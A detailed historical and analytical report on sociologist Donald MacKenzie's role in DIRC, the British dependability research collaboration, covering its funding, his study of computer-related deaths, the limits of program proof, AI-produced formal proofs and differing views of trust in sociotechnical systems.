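# Donald MacKenzie and DIRC, the British research collaboration on dependable computer systems (2000–2006)

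## What DIRC was and what MacKenzie did in it

The Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration on the Dependability of Computer-Based Systems (DIRC) was a British research project that ran from 2000 to 2006. It brought together computer scientists, psychologists, sociologists and statisticians at five universities: Newcastle, Edinburgh, Lancaster, York and City, in London. They studied what makes it reasonable to rely on a system made up of computers and the people who work with them. The project was funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the government's main funder of research in those fields. One of the Edinburgh investigators was Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had already spent about ten years studying how engineers and mathematicians come to trust computers.

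### The problem and its vocabulary

By 2000 engineers had become fairly good at building hardware and programs that seldom fail. Larger systems of computers, people and businesses did much worse. They were "often disastrously unsuccessful", according to the University of York's *DIRC* page, and led to huge financial losses or worse. The project's founders thought the cause was a lack of basic understanding of what happens when many computers and many people interact.

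They called the quality that such systems lacked "dependability". The University of Edinburgh's *Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration on Dependability* page describes this as a deliberately broad term, including reliability, security and availability. A system can have one of these and lack another. For example, a database that never loses an entry may still be easy to break into. Cliff Jones and Brian Randell, two Newcastle computer scientists, gave a more precise definition in a book from the project, Besnard, Gacek and Jones's *Structure for Dependability* (2006). They defined a system as dependable if its failures stay below a certain level. They added that the judgment that a system has failed always comes from another system, which may be a person or an office.

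DIRC used "computer-based system" to mean the hardware and software together with the people and the organisation around them. Jones and Randell gave the example of income tax collection, in which the whole national system, a single tax office, the computer in that office and one member of its staff are each a system. They warned that much fruitless disagreement comes from people having different systems in mind.

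A hospital ward can fail even when its electronic records program stores and displays every entry exactly as its specification (the statement of what it must do) demands. On a busy night, a nurse might give a drug, note the dose on paper and type it in two hours later. In the meantime, a doctor might read the screen and order a second dose. But if the staff know that the record runs late and ask the nurse before they prescribe, the ward may be quite safe with a record that is often wrong. Jones also had hospitals in mind when he explained the term. He pointed out in *Some Interdisciplinary Observations about Getting the “Right” Specification* that people use computers to good effect even when they know the information is imperfect, and that computers can in turn warn people who seem to be making a mistake.

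In this sociotechnical view, dependability belongs to the combination of technology, people and organisation, and nobody can judge it from the technology alone. The University of York's *INDEED* page, which describes DIRC's successor, gives this as the premise of the whole project. Someone who wants to know whether the ward's records are dependable therefore has to study the ward, which computer scientists have no special training to do.

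### The bid, the people and the money

EPSRC invited bids for several large "interdisciplinary research collaborations". Stuart Anderson, the computer scientist who led DIRC's Edinburgh group, wrote in his *Curriculum Vitae* that there were more than 120 proposals. Cliff Jones, who led the project from Newcastle, recalled in an oral history interview that twelve groups presented their cases in London and five won funding (Jones and Astarte, *Professor Cliff Jones*, 2019). Jones had spent most of his career on formal methods, the mathematical specification and proof of programs, and had moved to Newcastle in 1999 partly to join the bid. Bev Littlewood led the work at City, Alan Burns at York and Ian Sommerville at Lancaster. Jones counted more than fifty researchers across the project.

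Jones said that members from different disciplines talked past one another for the first year, with sociologists explaining what they meant by a method and computer scientists replying that to them it was not one. Working on a shared problem helped. In breast screening, two people read each X-ray image independently and then confer, and an experimental computer system was being offered as a replacement for the second reader. The computer was mildly useful on average, but DIRC's statisticians found that the less confident readers did better with its help and the most reliable readers did worse. Sociologists studied how the readers dealt with the surgeons. Jones's paper limits the statistical result to the conditions of the test, so the result does not settle how the system would perform in a working clinic. It does show that one cannot work out the accuracy of a reader using a computer from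 the accuracy of the computer.

MacKenzie's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the grant as GR/N13999, worth £7.8 million from July 2000 to June 2006, with about £1 million going to Edinburgh. Anderson gives a total of £7,331,719, with £1.5 million for Edinburgh, and lists a further £200,000 for five doctoral studentships. Jones remembered about £7 million at the outset and some extra money later, which may explain why the totals differ. The difference in Edinburgh's share is harder to explain, but on either figure the university received between about an eighth and a fifth of the money. City received £1.2 million, according to the Centre for Software Reliability's *DIRC* page (2004).

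Sources also differ a little on the dates. Edinburgh, York and City all give July 2000 to June 2006, so this report uses those dates. *Trust in Technology* (Clarke, Hardstone and colleagues, 2006), another of the project's books, gives a start in September 2000 and a length of seven years, and Jones, from memory, guessed 2001 to 2008.

### MacKenzie before DIRC

MacKenzie came to the University of Edinburgh in 1968 to study physics, changed to applied mathematics and graduated in 1972. In a published conversation, Schyfter and MacKenzie's *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (2018), he described himself as a radical in those years. He came across the university's Science Studies Unit through meetings of a society for social responsibility in science, took one of its courses without credit and stayed for a doctorate. The unit's members were then developing the sociology of scientific knowledge,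 which studies how social circumstances shape what scientists accept as true. Their approach, the "Strong Programme", required the same kind of explanation for beliefs that turned out right as for those that turned out wrong. MacKenzie applied it to British statistics. Three successive leaders of that field had been eugenicists, and he asked how this had affected their mathematics. The sociology department hired him in 1975, mainly because it needed someone to teach statistics, and he became a professor in 1992.

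His next major subject was the guidance of nuclear missiles, which he covered in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Designers can fire missiles on a test range but cannot rehearse a nuclear war, so any figure for a missile's accuracy depends on an argument from test results to performance in war. Computing raises a similar difficulty, since nobody can test a complicated program on every input it may receive. The title of MacKenzie's 1996 article "How do we know the properties of artefacts?" applies to both cases. During the 1990s he also wrote on supercomputers, on deaths in computer-related accidents and on mathematical proof by machine, the subject of his book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

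He did much of this in the company of Edinburgh's computer scientists. MacKenzie lists four joint grants from the years before DIRC:

| Project | Dates | Partners | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Processes in the Development of High-Integrity Computer Systems | October 1992 to September 1995 | Anderson, Carré, Tierney | £139,118 |
| Studies in the Sociology of Proof | July 1993 to February 1995 | Bundy | £48,500 |
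| Communication in Safety Cases | July 1993 to June 1996 | Anderson, Cleland, Bundy, Robertson, Stenning | £572,447 |
| Understanding Software Architecture | June 1997 to May 2000 | Anderson, Stenning | £158,755 |

"High-integrity" systems are those whose failure would be intolerable. A safety case is the evidence and argument a developer offers to show that a system is safe. The first project compared how different industries develop standards for high-integrity systems. According to Anderson, it influenced the standards through the group's links with Adelard, the consultancy that wrote Britain's military standards for safety-critical software.

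At Edinburgh, DIRC expanded an existing partnership. The last of the four grants ended in May 2000, and DIRC's began in July. Anderson dates his close work with MacKenzie and Robin Williams, another Edinburgh sociologist of technology, to 1982, four years before he joined the university. Neither Anderson nor MacKenzie lists a grant that they shared before October 1992, but there are signs of earlier contact. Eloína Peláez wrote a doctoral thesis on the "software crisis" under Anderson in 1988, and by 1991 she shared a grant with MacKenzie and Williams.

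When Jones set out DIRC's insights, he used MacKenzie's accident study to argue that program bugs cause only a small part of the harm. MacKenzie had published that study in 1994, six years before DIRC existed, so the project can't be credited with it.

### The evidence for his part in the project

MacKenzie was formally a member of DIRC. His own list of grants names him as an investigator alongside Jones, Anderson and Williams, and the University of Edinburgh page names three researchers: Luciana D'Adderio, MacKenzie and Williams. Anderson attributes MacKenzie's research on the stability of global financial markets to DIRC and its successor, and says it prompted new work on market mechanisms as a way of organising collaboration. Jones calls *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie's 2006 book on financial models, "a recent DIRC book". Anderson and Jones were well placed to know what he worked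 on, but they also had some reason to count a prominent colleague's book among the project's results.

The Economic and Social Research Council, EPSRC's counterpart for the social sciences, also supported the finance research. It gave MacKenzie a professorial fellowship in the "social studies of finance", worth £382,128, from April 2004 to March 2007. The fellowship overlapped with the last two years of DIRC, which were also the last two before the book came out. During the DIRC years he also had grants for work on military radar, the history of the wheelchair, genomics and missile defence. The CV lists grants and publications separately, so it does not show how much of the book each funder paid for.

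MacKenzie's publication list shows that he wrote mostly about finance from 2001 to 2006. Of his fifteen articles and book chapters from those years, eleven are on finance and four on computing and proof. One of the four, "A View from the Sonnenbichl" (2002), covers the history of software and system dependability, the subject DIRC studied. Stavridou published a commentary on it, *Dependability Then and Now* (2002). MacKenzie wrote none of the fifteen with Jones, Anderson, Williams or D'Adderio.

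MacKenzie also did not write for the project's two collective books of 2006. His absence from *Trust in Technology* is more telling, because eight of its contributors gave Edinburgh addresses, and Williams and D'Adderio, the other two people named on the university's page, co-wrote one of its chapters. *Structure for Dependability* has fewer sociologists, so one would not necessarily expect him there. Jones also did not mention MacKenzie in the ten minutes or so he spent recalling DIRC. The colleagues he remembered beside him at the London presentation were Williams and Michael Harrison of York.

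In his conversation with Schyfter, MacKenzie recalls his work on statistics, missiles, proof and finance but does not mention DIRC. It would be a mistake to read much into this, since Schyfter asked about the history of science and technology studies as a field, and a scholar looking back over forty years may well leave out the name of a grant.

In October 2005 MacKenzie co-edited, with Alan Bundy and two mathematicians, an issue of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* on the nature of mathematical proof. Jones, the leader of DIRC, published a short piece in the same issue. The two men were therefore at least taking part in one discussion about proof while DIRC was running, though nothing links the issue to DIRC funding.

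It is not known whether MacKenzie helped to write the bid, how much of his time the grant paid for, or whether he had any part in the breast-screening or hospital studies. Most likely, he was a senior scholar who pursued his own subjects within DIRC, at some distance from the fieldwork. However, the published record would look the same if he had done joint work that led to no publication.

### After 2006

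The partnership with Anderson continued in INDEED (Interdisciplinary Design and Evaluation of Dependability). MacKenzie's CV lists Edinburgh's grant as £392,988 from July 2006 to June 2010, while the University of York gives December 2010 as the end of the project. The participating universities, York, City, Edinburgh and St Andrews, aimed to turn DIRC's results into tools for people who design or assess systems, including a way to describe processes that unfold on very different time scales and methods for stating how much confidence a dependability argument deserves. Anderson also lists MacKenzie's market studies under INDEED, but financial markets were not among its four planned lines of research, which further suggests that MacKenzie followed his own agenda.

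According to his staff page, *Donald MacKenzie*, MacKenzie has since written about the credit crisis, carbon markets, high-frequency trading and online advertising, and is now beginning research on AI's foundation models and the agents built on them. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie 2026), an essay in the *London Review of Books* of 5 February 2026, is an early product of that research. It opens with a picture of Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, laid over a map of Manhattan. MacKenzie had thought the picture was the work of a critic, but then found that Mark Zuckerberg had posted it.

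## MacKenzie's case that dependability rests on human judgement

MacKenzie had two arguments that dependability rests on people as well as programs. The first was that program errors seemed to play a small part in the accidents covered by his 1994 study of fatal accidents. The second, drawn from the history of mathematical proof, was that people still have to take a good deal on trust even after someone has proved a program correct. He had largely formed both arguments before DIRC began.

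### Deaths in computer-related accidents

In the early 1990s no public agency kept records of computer-related deaths across industries and countries, so MacKenzie used reports that the computer scientist Peter Neumann had gathered in *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter founded in 1976, and, from 1985, on an online forum. He searched every issue for deaths up to the end of 1992, then found an official inquiry or independent investigation where he could. He explains this method in *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the study.

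MacKenzie's definitions were broad. A "computer" was any programmable electronic device, including an industrial robot or a pacemaker. A death was "computer-related" if the computer helped cause the accident, even if it had worked perfectly and an operator had misread it or trusted it too much. He left out deaths caused by weapons that worked as intended. He also left out the 1992 collapse of the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system, because the coroners seem to have thought that faster ambulances would not have saved the patients who died. In doubtful cases he generally included the death, so that critical readers could remove it.

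| Main cause | Deaths | Principal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physical failure or interference | 48 | Mostly suspected radio interference with military equipment |
| Software error | 30 | 28 soldiers in a missile attack, 2 radiotherapy patients |
| Interaction between people and computers | 988 plus "tens" | Airliners, warships, factory machinery, radiotherapy |
| Too little information | 9 | Various |

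Jones rounds the total to just over 1,100 deaths and the share due to program bugs to 3 percent, or about 30 people. Of these, 28 died in a single attack.

The "tens" were cancer patients at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary. In one form of radiotherapy the source of the beam is closer to the skin than usual, so staff had always reduced the dose by hand. In 1982 the hospital introduced a planning program that made the same correction automatically. Nobody realised this, so staff went on correcting the dose by hand for nine years, and about 1,000 patients received too little radiation. Each correction was right on its own, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

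In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The investigators' main hypothesis was that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but mistakenly set the aircraft to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The control unit showed either setting as a two-digit number, and the manufacturer later changed it to show the rate of descent in four digits. MacKenzie did not think such cases were simply human error. He argued that designers, who expect components to fail and install spares, should expect people to fail too.

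MacKenzie used the case of the USS *Vincennes* to argue against removing people from the system altogether, as an engineer might try to do in response to the 988 deaths. The *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its crew believed that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it as climbing. The crew of the *Sides*, a less computerised ship nearby, correctly judged the aircraft to be no threat. MacKenzie adopted an explanation from Gene Rochlin, who also studied technology and organisations, that crews who no longer piece the data together themselves may lose the ability to make sense of it. This is plausible, but the comparison between the two ships is weak evidence for it, because the *Vincennes* was also fighting off several small boats at the time.

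### How much the count can support

MacKenzie gave his total as 1,100 deaths, plus or minus 1,000. He thought that stricter definitions could exclude most of these deaths from the count and that better reporting could nearly double it. He had no figures for how much people used each kind of system, so he could not calculate the risk per flight or per treatment.

The ranking of causes is much more reliable than the percentage of deaths due to software errors. Three airliners account for 816 of the deaths, about three-quarters of the total. Without them, the share due to software errors rises from 3 percent to about 11, but interaction problems still come first, with at least 172 deaths. Interaction problems also lead by number of entries in MacKenzie's table, 17 to 2.

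Gaps in the reporting could have biased the result in either direction. The newsletter relied mostly on the English-language press and missed many deaths involving factory machinery, most of which would have been counted under interaction. But investigators may also have missed some software errors, because these leave no physical trace, while a broken part often survives a crash.

The causes are also hard to separate. The 28 soldiers died at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, but its computer could not store one tenth exactly in 24 binary digits, so its times were wrong by 0.0001 percent. An upgrade corrected the error in some parts of the program, but a programmer left out the correction in one place, and two versions of the time slowly drifted apart. After 100 hours of continuous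 running, they differed by about a third of a second, enough for the radar to lose a target as fast as a Scud. The army knew about the problem but assumed no crew would run the system for so long. A restart of about a minute would have cleared the error, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack. MacKenzie classed this as a software error, but one could also blame the army's assumption about how crews would behave.

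The data are now more than thirty years old, and a few later accidents could change the proportions. eWeek lists a Korean airliner that crashed in 1997, killing 225 people, after a software problem had impaired a radar that could have prevented the accident. Adding all these deaths to MacKenzie's software column raises its share to 19 percent. But the radar was a safeguard that failed to stop an accident already under way, so this case is no easier to classify than Dhahran.

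The small number of deaths from bugs also puzzled Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist and a founder of program proof. He gave a talk about it in Edinburgh in March 1994, which he later published as a paper. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare 1996) estimated that professional programmers left between one and ten errors in every thousand lines of code, any of which might be disastrous. Yet of the several thousand deaths linked to computers, Hoare attributed only about ten to software. He cited MacKenzie for this, although neither number matches the published study. Hoare thought the danger had been kept down by good management, testing, debugging and programming methods, together with "over-engineering", which means building in more checks than a system strictly needs.

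MacKenzie's own explanation was close to this last point. Designers distrusted computers, so they hesitated to let them control dangerous processes, and when they did, they added mechanical interlocks and backups. He called this a self-negating prophecy, because the belief that computers were dangerous had helped make them safe. If designers and operators came to believe computers were safe, they might drop the precautions. The accident data cannot confirm his explanation, because they do not include the accidents that interlocks prevented. But if he was right, the 3 percent figure is a poor guide to the harm bugs would do in systems whose designers trust software more.

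### Two ideals of proof

Program proof seems to avoid this dependence on caution. If engineers could prove that a program has no errors, it might not matter what anyone believed about it. *Mechanizing Proof* is a history of attempts to do this, and of related attempts to prove mathematical theorems by computer, and it describes two ideals of proof.

The first kind of proof is an argument that convinces mathematicians. It leaves out routine steps, and colleagues read it, look for gaps and use the result in their own work. The second is a formal derivation, a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A machine can check it without understanding it. MacKenzie's *Proof and the computer* (1996) had already made this distinction, connecting the first kind with the authority of mathematics and the second with that of logic. Britain's Ministry of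 Defence adopted a similar distinction in a software standard and ranked formal proof higher.

A formal proof can look very different from an ordinary mathematical proof of the same theorem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took up 129 pages. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's AI model Claude took 11 days to write a formal proof that ran to 13 million lines.

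In 1979 three computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued that only the first kind deserves the trust people place in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing it and using it, they wrote, and nobody can do this with a long, unreadable verification. One critic replied that a general election does not decide whether a theorem is correct. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proof, called their paper a medieval political pamphlet, but he agreed that long formal proofs were unconvincing and wanted short ones that people could understand.

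Mathematicians had a similar dispute about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked 1,936 map configurations. Some mathematicians objected that nobody could follow the whole argument. Appel and Haken answered that people make more mistakes than machines in calculations of this length. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts that Georges Gonthier produced a machine-checked version of about 60,000 lines in 2005. This greatly strengthened the case that the theorem is true, but it did not answer another complaint, that the proof gives no idea of why the theorem is true. Richard Clayton had repeated that complaint in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (2002), his review of MacKenzie's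 book for Times Higher Education.

MacKenzie did not take sides on whether proof is a matter of logic or of agreement. Brian Hayes, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2002), found him "not at all dogmatic" on the question. MacKenzie's case depends only on the claim that even a sound formal proof leaves some questions for people to answer.

### What a proved program leaves to trust

Suppose a tank of chemicals becomes dangerous at 80 °C, but someone has written 90 in the specification of its alarm. The specification then requires the alarm to sound exactly when the temperature reading, *r*, is 90 or more. The program turns the alarm on if *r* ≥ 90 and off if *r* < 90. These two cases cover every possible reading, and in both the program does what the specification requires, which proves it correct. The proof is still valid, but at 85 °C the tank is dangerous and the alarm is silent.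 To find the mistake, someone has to know about the chemicals. Jones, a specialist in formal methods, called it "somewhat pointless" to prove a program correct against a specification that does not reflect the real need.

Suppose someone corrects the threshold to 80. The proof treats *r* as an ordinary whole number, but the alarm's chip may store it in eight binary digits, which can represent only the numbers from −128 to 127. A reading of 130 would become −126, and the alarm would stop just as the tank got very hot. Engineers can avoid this by including the chip's arithmetic in the proof, but they have to trust their description of the chip. The philosopher James Fetzer went further in 1988 and called program proof a "category mistake", because programs run on physical machines and no proof can guarantee what a physical object will do.

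MacKenzie had studied an attempt to close this gap with VIPER, a microprocessor from a Ministry of Defence laboratory. Its developers set out to prove that its design met a formal specification. The press called it mathematically perfect, but computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, sharply criticised the claim. A businessman who had bought a licence for the chip sued the ministry, but his company failed before the case came to a hearing. MacKenzie predicted more such lawsuits, including some about which rules of logic a proof may use.

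The checking program may contain errors too, and could accept a proof with a false step. Hayes noted that the developers of one proof program, ACL2, were using it to prove its own implementation correct. The mathematician Philip J. Davis, in *Some Random Thoughts Generated by Reading the Article of Donald Mackenzie*, largely agreed with MacKenzie and thought that all such efforts ended in "infinite regress", since each checker needs another to check it. The regress exists but may not matter much in practice, because an undetected error in a short checker that many experts have examined is a far smaller worry than a wrong number in the specification.

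Finally, people have to decide whether a proof is good enough for a particular use, and then use the system as its designers expected. Before two missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in 1987, the operator of its warning system had switched off the audible alarm because it gave too many false warnings. A perfect proof of the tank's alarm would not stop an operator from switching it off too.

### Cultures of proving, and two commentaries

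During the DIRC years MacKenzie developed the idea of two ideals into that of several "cultures of proving". In the abstract of a Princeton lecture, *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, MacKenzie (2003) suggested that people who prove things by computer had formed their own cultures, distinct from that of ordinary mathematics. He also mentioned tensions within automated proving, and a theorem prover whose construction reflected national security priorities. His article "Computing and the Cultures of Proving" followed in 2005, in the Royal Society issue he co-edited. In the editors' summary, *The Nature of Mathematical Proof*, Bundy, Atiyah and colleagues (2005) describe a disagreement between people who regard proof as a social process in which computers cannot take part and the many computer scientists who reply that verifications are so long, and people so prone to error,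 that only a complete machine check is good enough for a safety-critical system.

The idea of cultures helps explain why the VIPER proof could satisfy one group of experts and not another, but it does not settle which group's standard a buyer or regulator should adopt.

MacKenzie's historical essay on dependability, *A View from the Sonnenbichl* (2000), drew two published commentaries. He presented it at a conference in Paderborn three months before DIRC began, and started from the 1968 Garmisch conference, which made "software engineering" a common term. Stavridou, writing as a practising software engineer, called the essay insightful and added examples from her own work. Mahr, in *Commentary on Donald MacKenzie, "A View from the Sonnenbichl"* (2002), objected that a historian and sociologist might take too narrow a view and neglect the commercial side of developing and maintaining software.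 He argued that commercial pressures may limit dependability much more than engineers' skills do. MacKenzie's list of publications includes no reply to Mahr, though it does include a reply to a critic in another dispute.

The objection is less damaging to MacKenzie's work as a whole. In his 1996 article, he warned that commercial and regulatory pressures tempt specialists to claim certainty for their proofs. In his accident study, he mentioned pressure to keep production going as a possible reason why workers approach robots without switching them off. But he did not try to measure how much harm such pressures do, so Mahr's claim that they may matter most remains open.

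### What cheaper proof changes

Cost was one of the commercial obstacles to proof. In 2002 Clayton wrote that fifty years of work on verification had produced nothing of significant practical use, and Hayes observed that programmers seldom tried to prove large programs correct. Both descriptions are out of date. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). Experts had spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system.

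In one typical result, Claude proved that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, such as reading data from the wrong place, on any input up to a certain size. The proof is about the compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out, so users do not have to trust the compiler, which translates what programmers write into those instructions. They do not have to trust Claude's reasoning either. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people would not read such proofs, but wrong to think that this would doom them.

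The specification still depends on people. Almost every program should be free of memory errors, so Anthropic could look for the same kind of property in 123 libraries with very different purposes. But the tank's alarm would pass a check for memory errors whether its threshold was 80 or 90. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that expertise still matters, but the alarm example supports them. Wayne (2026) adds in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that some properties cannot be expressed in a given verification language.

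AI may also make it harder for people to supply this judgement. Gavran (2026) notes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that when AI agents write programs, people are left with a gap in their understanding of the code. Rochlin had a similar worry about the crew of the *Vincennes*. A programmer who writes an alarm by hand has to type the threshold, and may wonder where it came from.

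MacKenzie counted deaths from accidents, and software without errors would have prevented only about 30 of them. His figures do not measure the value of the new proofs, because Anthropic's main reason for the project was the threat of deliberate attack, now that AI models can easily find and exploit bugs.

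## Three views of trust within DIRC

MacKenzie's colleagues in DIRC agreed with him that dependability involves people as well as programs, but they had different ideas about trust. The engineers and statisticians thought trust should follow from evidence. A group of organisational researchers in Edinburgh looked at how organisations standardise and divide their work. The ethnographers, most of them at Lancaster, thought people show their trust in a system in how they use it every day.

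### Trust that evidence can justify

In a book edited by Besnard and colleagues, Jones and Randell defined dependability as the ability to deliver a service "that can justifiably be trusted". They defined trust as "accepted dependence", which may be unthinking or even unwilling. A company may trust its payroll system because it has no alternative, so people can trust a system that isn't dependable. Jones and Randell also suggested gauging someone's trust in a system by how little that person does to protect themselves against its failures.

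They divided problems into faults, errors and failures. One of their examples of reliability is an accurate count of the free beds in a hospital. If a programmer writes the counting program so that it ignores patients who leave after midnight, that mistake is a fault. When a patient goes home at 1 a.m., the system's memory still lists the bed as occupied, which is an error. If a manager then asks for the number of free beds and gets a figure that is one too low, the system has failed. If the morning staff correct the entry before anyone asks, there is an error but no failure. For the hospital as a whole, the wrong figure is a fault in one of its parts, and it may lead the hospital to turn a patient away. Designers can break this chain by putting checks at the boundaries between systems.

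The counting system cannot determine whether it has failed. Someone has to compare its figure with what it was supposed to provide, and that specification may exist only in people's heads. A manager may take "free" to mean empty, while a ward sister takes it to mean empty, clean and staffed. Jones and Randell would appeal to a larger system that encloses both, such as the hospital's management. The larger system may also be wrong, and they compare this with the British courts, where higher courts hear appeals from lower ones. If there is no higher level, the two sides have to agree, accept arbitration, use force or leave the dispute unresolved.

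In a later chapter of the same book, Bloomfield and Littlewood asked how an assessor should combine arguments that draw on different kinds of statistical evidence. The nuclear industry paid for part of this work. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) compared the approach with multi-version software, in which developers write several programs for the same job, hoping they will not all fail together. Similarly, a developer might support a safety claim with both a proof and a set of tests, in case one is misleading.

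Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the proof is misleading and a 10 percent chance that the tests are. If the two are independent, there is only a 1 percent chance that both are misleading. But the proof and the tests may use the same specification. If there is a 4 percent chance that the specification is wrong, and such an error would make both misleading, the chance that both are misleading is at least 4 percent. A second argument therefore adds the most confidence when it does not share the assumptions of the first.

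### Standards and the organisation of work

Engineers often try to make organisations more dependable by standardising their records and procedures, so that distant sites can rely on each other's work. Hardstone, D'Adderio and Williams studied three organisations doing this, in a chapter of the book by Clarke and colleagues. MacKenzie was not one of the authors.

ComputerCo, an electronics manufacturer, wrote detailed rules so that two sites would make the same product in exactly the same way, but it could not put everything its workers knew into them. MotorCo, a car manufacturer, had two engineering groups that worked differently and used different database languages. It gave them a single database and a common way of describing the product, but some incompatibilities remained and new bottlenecks appeared. NHS Urban, a hospital, introduced a computer-based record for several health professions.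 People had previously mediated between these professions, which had helped make the data dependable. The new system made mediation harder, and the data became less dependable.

All three organisations partly succeeded, but their attempts also created new ways for things to go wrong. Hardstone and her co-authors concluded that standards work only if they are negotiable and leave some room for local differences. This fits MacKenzie's Staffordshire radiotherapy case, in which two adjustments, each correct on its own, caused harm when combined.

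Graham Button of Xerox's research centre in Grenoble, who introduced the book, drew attention to another comparison in the chapter, between two organisations that used the same technology with very different levels of reliability. This is good evidence for the sociotechnical view, but weaker evidence about what caused the difference, since two organisations usually differ in many ways.

### Trust in everyday use

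Button took his account of trust from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who treated it as a background expectation that people notice only when something disrupts it. Garfinkel asked his students to keep questioning what their relatives meant while the family watched television, and the conversations soon became unpleasant. Button thought trust in technology works in much the same way. People step into a lift without thinking, but if it judders they will be wary of it next time.

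Clarke, Hughes, Rouncefield and Hemmings studied how managers found beds in a group of three hospitals in the north of England. After a traffic accident, the information system showed that the hospitals were at "minus nine beds", or nine short of what they expected to need. The manager responsible for orthopaedics did what she called the "usual rituals". She walked round the wards looking for empty beds, read the boards that listed them and asked the ward sisters what their figures really meant. She found that the hospitals could cope. The staff regarded this checking as part of using the system, so they did not conclude that the system was useless.

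A ward sister may have a good reason for giving the hospital's computer system a wrong figure. Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury, in the *Introduction* to a book on responsibility, describe a sister whose system does not let her reserve a bed for a patient who is due later. She keeps the bed by not reporting that it is vacant. This meets her responsibility to the patient but not her responsibility to give the hospital an accurate count. The example is more an illustration than a finding, as Dobson and his co-authors had heard of something like it from a colleague.

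Voß and three Edinburgh colleagues found a similar gap at EngineCo, a diesel engine factory. Its computer system could confirm that an engine was "buildable" only if all the parts were available. This definition made little difference to the workers, who started engines with parts missing when demand was high and finished them when the parts arrived. The control room staff also mixed simple and complicated engines so that the assembly workers could meet their targets.

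### Where the three views part

If the specification required an accurate bed count, Jones and Randell would have to say that the system failed when it showed minus nine. The ethnographers regarded it as dependable enough for the job. Much of this disagreement disappears once both sides specify whether they mean the records or the hospitals, since only the records failed. Jones and Randell also let users decide how many failures are acceptable, and the manager evidently found these acceptable.

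The views still differ on whose acceptance should count. The manager was content to walk round the wards, but a patient waiting for a bed might not have been content with that, and after a larger accident the manager might not have had time to do it. The ethnographers described what she accepted, while the engineers would also ask whether she should accept it. The Edinburgh standardisation study suggests that the hospital could also become less dependable if it tightened up its records and removed the informal contacts through which she corrected them.

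The engineers distinguish justified trust from actual trust so that they can say when trust is misplaced. Button was more interested in how people judge a system in practice, whether or not engineers would agree with them. Everyday experience is a good guide to a bed count, which staff can check by walking down a corridor, though it is a much poorer guide to rare disasters. Someone who has taken a lift a thousand times knows that it seldom judders, but has learned little about whether its cable will snap.

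The ethnographers also hoped that their observations would guide design. Button called the book a sociology "for" design and engineering rather than a sociology "of" them. MacKenzie's histories of missile guidance and program proof are closer to the sociology "of" engineering, because they explain how engineers came to believe what they did. But ethnography takes a long time, and a study of one hospital may not apply to another. Martin and Sommerville tried to address this by drawing ten recurring patterns of cooperation from earlier studies, so that a designer could look up a workplace similar to their own. Hardstone and her co-authors advised designers more generally to leave room for local variation.

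### Computer prompts in breast screening

DIRC's work on breast screening provides evidence on all of these disagreements. The researchers studied the R2 ImageChecker, a program that marks places on a breast X-ray that may show cancer. These marks, called "prompts", were meant to draw the attention of the person reading the X-ray, who would then decide whether to recall the patient for more tests.

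Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, first modelled the procedure that the designers intended. The reader searches the X-ray alone and then looks at anything else the program has marked, so a sign of cancer goes unnoticed only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(program misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is zero if they miss cancers independently and positive if the same cancers tend to be hard for both. Strigini and his co-authors doubted that readers would keep to this procedure, so they also proposed a model in which the program can affect everything the reader does. The vertical bar means "given that":

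P(reader wrong) = P(program right) × P(reader wrong | program right) + P(program wrong) × P(reader wrong | program wrong)

They tried this with invented figures. Suppose the program misses 41 percent of difficult cancers, and readers miss 40 percent of them when the program is right and 90 percent when it is wrong. Then readers miss 0.59 × 0.4 + 0.41 × 0.9, or 60.5 percent, of difficult cancers. If difficult cancers are a tenth of the total, making the program ten times more reliable on them reduces the share of all cancers missed from 18.9 to 17.1 percent. The same improvement on the easy cancers reduces it only to 18.7 percent, because readers do almost as well on those when the program is wrong as when it is right.

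Jones cited this paper for the finding that the best readers did worse, but a draft from December 2002 contains only the model and its invented figures. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) provides the actual numbers, from a reanalysis of an earlier trial. Fifty readers had each examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts and once without, in random order. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to the share of cancers that readers caught or the share of healthy patients they cleared.

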